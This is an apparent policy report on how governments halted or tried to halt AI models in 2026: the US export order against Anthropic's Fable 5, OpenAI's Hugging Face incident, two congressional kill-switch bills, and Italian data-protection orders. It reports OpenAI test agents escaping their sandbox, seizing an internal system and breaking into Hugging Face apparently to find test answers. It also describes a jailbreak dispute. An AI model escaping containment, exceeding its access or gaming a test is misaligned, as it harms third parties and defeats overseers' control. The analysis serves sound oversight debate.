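The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) raised another theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might themselves be the export. This theory avoids the problem of access, but it supports a ban on certain answers better than a ban on the whole model.

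Four members of the House, from both parties, asked Lutnick whether he had carried out the consultation and public notice that the statute requires before the government can control an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The department lifted it a week later, after 18 days. A halt this short can end before a court decides whether it was lawful. In 2010, a judge took 23 days to block the first drilling moratorium after Deepwater Horizon.

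### Why it was so fast

Anthropic and its cloud partners ran the models on their own servers, so withdrawing them meant refusing requests rather than recovering copies. The FDA needed nearly all of its field staff to retrieve the poisonous elixir in 1937, whereas officials in 2026 had to contact only one company and could reach its chief executive, Dario Amodei, by telephone.

Lutnick also had standing authority, or at least a claim to it that Anthropic chose not to defy. He did not have to publish evidence, consult anyone outside the government or persuade Congress. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a Transformer article by a supporter of AI oversight, called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Skipping those steps made the order faster and also harder for outsiders to challenge.

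Two further conditions were specific to Anthropic. First, the company had just filed for a stock market listing and had strong reasons not to risk criminal penalties. Second, Amazon had noticed the problem. Amazon sells Anthropic computing power and is a major investor in it, so it had the skill to test Fable 5 and the connections to get its concerns heard. Nolan reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it remains unclear whether Amazon ran the tests at the government's request.

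### What stayed online

The order named two models. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online, as did all of its rivals' models. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

Anthropic's later tests make that distinction look doubtful for this flaw. In its account of the redeployment, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic tried on that task could do the same, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, anyone who wanted to repeat Amazon's exercise on the night of 12 June could have used a different model,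 including one from a company outside American control.

The models stayed intact on Anthropic's servers. The order barred the company's foreign staff from using them, but not its American staff. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5.

### The dispute over the flaw

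Officials said they had acted as a last resort. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

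The news site Semafor also reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic told the site that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow. It said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its faults, which is ordinary defensive work, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

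The company's statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of minor vulnerabilities, but its account of 30 June also mentioned the exploit code. The finding is therefore somewhat more serious than the company first suggested, even if weaker models could write the same code.

Anthropic and the officials were partly arguing about different questions. Anthropic tested what the jailbreak had produced and found that anyone could get it elsewhere. Officials were worried about what else it might produce, since Anthropic itself had described the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed none of those special abilities. Testing a handful of past answers cannot completely rule out worse ones, but on the public evidence Anthropic has the stronger case about this jailbreak.

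Most outside specialists who commented took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the response "seems way out of line" with the research. She had read Amazon's report, but she got it from Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

Others had more sympathy for the government. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. He wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition", a government eventually believes you (quoted by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, thought the order might reflect a legitimate security concern or might be disproportionate. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing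 System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) attacks the administration's approach throughout, but concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. These writers defend the idea that a government may need to stop a model, but none of them shows that this jailbreak was dangerous.

Many people suspected the order was retaliation. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). That dispute was separate from the export order, and Sacks denied any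 connection. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks after the order also counts against retaliation as the only motive, although the government threatened only Anthropic with prosecution.

### Eighteen days to agree on terms

Lutnick wrote in the letter that the requirement would last "until further notice", and on 18 June the House members were still asking him what Anthropic had to do to have it removed. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in the talks, and four days later he dropped the controls altogether. It had taken 18 days to agree on how to restore the models, compared with about a day for officials to get them switched off.

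Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless requests during routine programming. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had prompted the department's order. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong".

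The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for official testing. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements again if circumstances changed (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*).

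The halt hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Legion LegalTech told the court it had suffered "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, and French politicians called for AI that no foreign government could shut off. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warned that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch to other countries' technology, even if it is worse.

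Collingridge expected a technology to become harder to control as people came to depend on it. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short a time for customers to depend deeply on that one model, but they had already built their businesses around access to whichever model was the best available.

### From a voluntary framework to case-by-case approval

Ten days before the order, the administration had chosen a gentler method. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to set up secret tests of AI systems' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for government access. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", and the framework would let developers give the government access to those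 models for up to 30 days.

The text sets this at 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", so a public launch could come later. News reports usually describe it as 30 days before release. The text also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

OpenAI was the next company to launch a model of this class. The White House's cyber and science offices asked it to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch for 26 June. The company held a limited preview that day instead.

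The framework did not exist yet, so OpenAI and the government improvised. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not crossed OpenAI's threshold for critical hacking ability. In tests on two web browsers, it had found the building blocks of an attack but had not assembled a working one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did not want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against attacks.

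The administration cleared OpenAI's GPT 5.6 on 7 July, and the public got it on 9 July (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). The delay was 13 days. Altman told CNBC that there had been a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, according to Fortune (2026).

Agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, close to the deadline, but the administration declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about it.

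Critics call the result a de facto licensing system. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the same administration, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. A person familiar with the June order told Axios that companies would not "screw with the White House" after seeing it. The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism, since a president could approve one company's model and hold back its competitor's without explaining either decision.

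The critics' description seems fair for the few most capable models. The June letter to Anthropic literally imposed a licence requirement, and an official said at the time that any future model at or above the Mythos level would need to go through the administration before release. On paper, the administration's framework is voluntary and OpenAI agreed to a request, but a company that has watched a rival lose its best product for 18 days is not entirely free to refuse. Most AI systems fall well below the Mythos level and need no permission.

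### Whether review before release removes the lag

Review before release is appealing because officials can find dangerous flaws earlier. If they find one before the public can use the model, no customers lose a service and no attacker gets a few days to exploit the flaw.

The cost in time is modest. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of

2^(30/110) ≈ 1.2

in 30 days, so the best public model would be about a fifth behind the developer's best. Adding a 13-day limited launch like GPT-5.6's raises the factor to about 1.3. A fixed delay also leaves the release cadence unchanged, since every launch moves back by the same amount.

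That holds only if reviewers keep up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 17 large models in 2025. If each had spent 30 days in review, the government would have been reviewing 1.4 models at a time on average, and sometimes several, because releases cluster. Not all of them would have needed a review, but CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has had about $30 million in total funding since 2024, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

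Fable 5 is evidence that a review can miss problems, or at least fail to settle them. In the weeks before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Amazon's report came two days after the launch. Either the official testers had not found the technique, or they had found something like it and thought it unimportant. A review can help detect the dangers reviewers know to look for sooner, but a public launch lets far more people try a wider range of things.

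Some of the lag also becomes harder to see, because a developer can keep using a model internally while the government examines it, and outsiders may not know the model exists. A voluntary framework does not end the lag either. The June letter was binding, but it applied to two models for 18 days and set no standard for the next one. Under a secret framework, other developers have little to prepare for, and the public cannot check whether the government is following it.

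Rasser proposes a review that would do more to remove the lag. A new agency would examine each frontier model for 30 days, largely in parallel with the developer's own testing, so the review would add little delay. If someone reported an acute threat after release, the agency would have 72 hours to check that specific claim against its existing results. It could then order a temporary remedy, such as a patch, closer monitoring or narrower access, and would have to justify the order in writing within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

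If this system had existed in June, Fable 5 might have stayed online until Sunday evening instead of Friday night. Those two extra days would have been a real risk if Sacks was right about the jailbreak. If Anthropic was right, the agency would probably have asked for a patch and nobody would have lost access. Creating Rasser's agency would require a statute, and Congress has usually taken much longer than 18 days to pass one.

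## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and the bills that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal tests of AI agents' hacking ability when the agents got out of their isolated test environment and reached the internet. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for answers to the test.

The June order took effect within hours because Fable 5 was a public product and Anthropic could cut off its users' access. Most of the activity at Hugging Face, however, came from a model with no public users, which OpenAI (2026) described as an internal research prototype it never intended to release.

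### Eight weeks from the first warning

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff trace it to a hacking test but advise against stopping it |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of a shared internal system, and shut that system down |
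| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts another investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and blocks the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a training pause and new safeguards |
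| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report. About eight weeks passed between the first sign staff noticed and the day the company blocked the test.

For several days, Hugging Face and OpenAI each knew only part of what had happened. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI did not know that they had harmed anyone. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. The companies compared evidence on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got in.

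OpenAI could have found out sooner. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion. The decision to let the test run may have seemed more reasonable at the time, because a test that asks models to attack computer systems will set off alarms about attacks even when nothing has gone wrong. The response to the second alert is harder to excuse. Staff had found agents in control of an internal system, yet the tests were running again two days later. OpenAI concedes that its incident managers did not understand at the time how much the agents were communicating with one another. The company wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

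### Why withdrawing a product would not have helped

A government that knew everything on 11 July could have ordered OpenAI to take its products offline, but the tests would have continued. Although GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model in the incident, was on public sale by then, the agents were using separate copies with reduced safeguards.

Officials had been reviewing GPT-5.6 during the same weeks, and they cleared it on 7 July, the day the tests resumed. The review covered which customers could have the model, but the danger came from inside the company, mostly from a different model that OpenAI had no plans to sell.

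The agents' speed was a further obstacle. Once they could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers. In June, about a day passed between Amazon's warning and the shutdown of Fable 5. Officials working at that pace would have been too late even with an immediate warning.

OpenAI also took longer to shut down its internal model than Anthropic had taken to cut off public access. It stopped the hacking tests within about a day of the 19 July alert. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down the model's whole family, but on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed. A company may be running the same model in many internal experiments, and it has to find them all to shut the model down.

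An order to halt a model like this one would have to cover internal use, and no American law clearly allowed such an order. Even Lutnick's June letter had left Anthropic's American staff free to use Fable 5. No customer is there to notice trouble in a company's internal tests, and in July the first outsider to notice was the victim, so officials would also need some way to learn about such trouble.

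### What OpenAI stopped on its own

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company had also paused some other training, the first time it had paused training over safety. The two-week pause was over by 18 August, but the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold that day.

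Eight days later, OpenAI was still pausing some work and delaying its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. GPT-6 Astra was available by 9 November.

OpenAI had another reason for the pause. It had concluded that Astra, which it said was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety policy. That policy committed it to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further protections. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. The policy commitment was triggered within weeks of the public embarrassment over the incident, and outsiders cannot tell how much effect either would have had alone.

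The two-week pause was short compared with the release cadence. OpenAI's recent large models came out 59 days apart or less on average, and at the fast doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 9% in two weeks. The new safeguards may burden the company more than the pause did, because OpenAI expected them to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training.

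One of those safeguards changes what happens after an alert. On 27 June the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, monitoring software should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate already knowing how the incident unfolded. Monitoring did raise alerts in June and July, but people misjudged them.

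No law required any of these steps, and OpenAI can reverse them. But California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so the state could enforce the one-hour rule if OpenAI added it to its framework.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill covers companies that offer customers an AI system built with more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices and that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

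Such a company would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down completely. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the model of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
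- a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a covered incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

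Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue test would lose a year's revenue from the technology in 25 days. Illinois's penalty, by comparison, is $1,000 a day.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the Hugging Face intrusion and the export law "awkwardly" used to take Fable 5 offline, and states that the bill addresses the problems both incidents caused. The bill's text probably doesn't cover either incident.

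A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points this out and adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, which the research model was not. On the first point, a government lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reasonably claim that exemption.

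The Fable 5 case fits no better, because the model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused measurable damage. The Secretary could act only after an incident "has occurred", so a warning about what a model might do would not be enough.

Another gap, which Lieu has acknowledged, is that the bill as written would not affect models with open weights (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

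### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on the same day. It would do more before an incident than the AI Kill Switch Act would.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with requirements that increase with a developer's revenue and AI spending. All developers covered would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate,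 including for internal use.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Who can order a halt | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Grounds for a halt | A covered incident has occurred outside testing | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Does a halt reach internal use? | Doubtful | Yes |
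| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |

The 72-hour clock would start when a developer had enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. Loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, which would correct the main flaw in California's definition. If the research model was above the compute threshold, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July, three days after it linked its agents to the intrusion.

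An earlier report might have been more useful. On 5 July OpenAI's staff learned that agents had taken over an internal system. If that was a loss of control, the 72-hour reporting deadline would have been 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that a model misbehaving inside a test was still under its control.

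The emergency power would cover a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without notice if the danger left no time for it. That order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and the Secretary would have to publish the reasons for it, redacted where necessary. Federal officials could not use any other law to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out another export-control letter on that basis.

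Using this power requires a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Officials could have argued that a model able to escape its test and break into another company posed such a risk, but the harm it did at Hugging Face was far below that threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act has a lower harm threshold but exempts tests, while the FRONTIER Act covers tests but requires a catastrophic risk. Officials would have had trouble using either bill to halt OpenAI's research model on 11 July.

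Two other provisions might become outdated or leave gaps. Commerce could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but could not lower it, even if training became more efficient. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting. That ban has no delayed start, while Commerce would have 180 days to set up its reporting system and developers would have at least a year to publish frameworks. Depending on how courts read "new", companies could go months without state duties before the federal ones began.

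According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan published an outline of a revision on 19 November that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but she had not released the revised text by the end of the month.

### A bill in two days and no law by December

Members of Congress submitted two bipartisan bills within two days of the disclosure, using texts that already existed. This speed doesn't show that Congress now legislates faster than it did after the Exxon Valdez spill and the Colgan Air crash, when it took about a year and a half to pass a law.

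The posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026), three days before Hugging Face reported the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. The FRONTIER Act developed from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had circulated by early June (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). That proposal already included incident reporting and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The incident brought the bills publicity and gave their supporters a new argument. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, said the escape was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER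 Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

Having a draft ready is still an advantage, as it was for the US drug law of 1938. But Congress added to that draft in response to the poisonings. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after learning of a serious incident that began in a test, and the bill still contained its exemption for testing. More time could have produced a better bill, and a committee can still amend this one.

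Introducing a bill is also easier than passing one. By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracking page, showed no action on the FRONTIER Act after it was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Neither was law by 5 December, 137 days after OpenAI's disclosure. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grew about 2.4-fold in that time.

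Lieu wants his bill to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills expire. If it does, the lag from disclosure to statute will be under six months. Only one of the ten disasters people often cite as the origin of safety laws, the Titanic, led to a first major rule faster. The emergency power could apply at once, but Homeland Security would also have to write rules on who must keep a shutdown capability and how. The bill allows 90 days for this, whereas workplace safety standards with set deadlines took an average of 55 months.

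Meanwhile, officials used powers they already had. In late August the European Commission sent companies formal requests for information, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. Other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. These steps may establish what happened and who is liable, but none of them restricted a model, and the only halt was one OpenAI imposed on itself.

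Lieu will have more influence in the next Congress, where he will chair the House Democratic caucus and his party will control the House. On 1 December he said he would release a bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). He wants Congress to set broad standards and leave the details to agencies, since detailed requirements in a statute might need revisiting as the technology changes. That would make the law easier to update, but it would move more of the delay from Congress to the agencies, as happened with the rule on pilots' qualifications after the Colgan Air crash.

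## Blocking orders in Italy and models with open weights

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data in ChatGPT. In January 2025 it gave a similar order to the companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Both times it relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot has to process what people type to answer them, so in practice such an order bans the chatbot itself.

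| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Data leak on 20 March 2023 | Sudden popularity, then an unsatisfactory reply to the Garante's questions |
| Order | 30 March 2023, temporary | 30 January 2025, "definitive" |
| Speed | 10 days after the leak | 2 days after the first questions |
| Effect | OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy by 1 April | App already gone from Italian stores, website still working |
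| Conditions for return | Seven changes by 30 April, two more duties later | None listed |
| Outcome | Back on 28 April, 29 days after the order | Ban still in force a year later |
| Penalty | €15 million fine in November 2024, annulled in March 2026 | None mentioned in the Garante's July 2026 summary of its work in 2025 |

### ChatGPT's four weeks offline

The leak came from a software fault that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. The Garante opened an investigation after reading about the leak in the press, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later fined OpenAI. Officials soon also suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, had not told people about it, gave out false information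 about them and did not check users' ages.

The Garante's president issued the emergency order on his own authority, and the board ratified it nine days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and stop offering ChatGPT there immediately, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

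OpenAI and the Garante's board met by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine conditions. The Garante would suspend the block once OpenAI had met the first seven, which required the company, among other things, to explain how it trained on personal data, let people object to that use, let them have false information about themselves corrected or deleted, and ask users their age. The other two, a plan for proper age verification and a public information campaign, could follow later. On 28 April OpenAI said that ChatGPT was available in Italy again.

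OpenAI could meet all seven conditions without retraining a model, and it spent most of the four weeks on notices, forms and an age question. For false statements about people, for instance, it told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct them, and offered a form and an email address for requests.

The Garante took much longer to impose a penalty, fining OpenAI more than 19 months after the leak. In March 2026, Rome's court of first instance annulled the fine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU office leads any cross-border case. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that office in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, and the court held that the Garante should have handed the case over then.

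The judge struck down the Garante's fine on jurisdiction, the first of OpenAI's ten objections. The judge did not rule on the other nine, so no court has decided whether the company broke the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the ruling as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. The judge also noted that any national authority may still take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, so an authority in the Garante's position could still issue an emergency order.

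### Why the DeepSeek order had so little effect

On 28 January 2025, when DeepSeek's app was near the top of download charts, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what data they collected and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they had not entered the Italian market, that they had removed the app from Italian stores, and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante found that the website still worked for registered users. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered the companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy and warned of fines and criminal penalties.

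The companies left the website running, and Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who already had the app could still use it. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers, but the association did not block anything. Italian law gave the Garante no power to make providers block a site over privacy, although such powers exist for illegal betting and pirated football.

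None of this was due to open weights, because DeepSeek's chatbot is a hosted service like ChatGPT, and its phone app only connects to the company's servers. DeepSeek could have cut off its Italian users as quickly as OpenAI did. But it had no office in Italy and apparently little to lose there.

DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. At the regulator's request, it pulled its app from Korean stores on 15 February 2025, then fixed most of the problems officials had found and returned on 28 April (Christakis and Raj, 2026). *DeepSeek One Year Later* attributes this cooperation to the value of the Korean market and the reputation of the regulator, which had once ordered a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Only new downloads were halted, and existing Korean users kept their access throughout.

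European authorities had mixed results. DeepSeek appointed an EU representative within a week of being ordered to by Greece's regulator. Berlin's regulator asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app from their German stores, but neither removed it. Italy's competition authority closed a separate case in December 2025 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its answers might be false, according to Cordone's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The company met narrow demands that required little of it, but Christakis and Raj found the Italian ban still in force after a year, and Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull’attività 2025* (2026) mentions neither a penalty nor an end to the ban.

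### What an order can reach once the weights are public

Even if DeepSeek had shut its website to Italians, they could have used its models, because the company had published the weights under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them. An Italian firm could run a copy on its own servers and send no data to China. That would have been an improvement for the Garante, whose complaints included DeepSeek's storage of Italians' data there.

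Open weights are a serious problem for a government that wants to stop a dangerous model. The developer of a hosted model can refuse requests, but users of an open model have their own copies. The developer has no connection to those copies and no complete list of who holds them. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, a large model with open weights. Forkast points out that people can copy its 1.4 terabytes of weights to other sites and run them on machines with no internet connection. They can also remove the safeguards.

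An order could still do a good deal:

- Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete the files, which prevents new downloads from that site but not from copies elsewhere.
- Cloud providers that run the model for customers can stop offering it. This matters more for the biggest models, because 1.4 terabytes is far too much for an ordinary computer's memory and most people will use someone else's servers.
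- Businesses that have built the model into a product have addresses and lawyers, and most would stop using it if it became illegal. Some also have to follow the developer's licence, which *Data Points*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, called restrictive in *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

An order against an open model could not stop anyone who has a copy and enough chips, and who is willing to ignore the order or lives where nobody enforces it. That includes criminal groups and hostile governments. The order would therefore greatly reduce ordinary use but hardly affect deliberate misuse. This might be good enough for concerns about privacy or bad advice to consumers, but it is nearly useless against cyberattacks, the concern behind the US order of June 2026.

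Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after the company released R1, according to a US government evaluation that Christakis and Raj cite. They conclude that regulators had no discernible effect on DeepSeek's worldwide growth. The figure is less striking than it looks, because DeepSeek was little known beforehand and the count covers the whole world. Few people used DeepSeek in Europe and North America, where regulators were most active.

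### The twelve days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out

Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026 (24 October in Beijing). At first people could use it only through the company's apps and API. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and they appeared on Hugging Face on schedule. Until then, Moonshot could have switched the model off, because for those twelve days it was available only as a hosted service.

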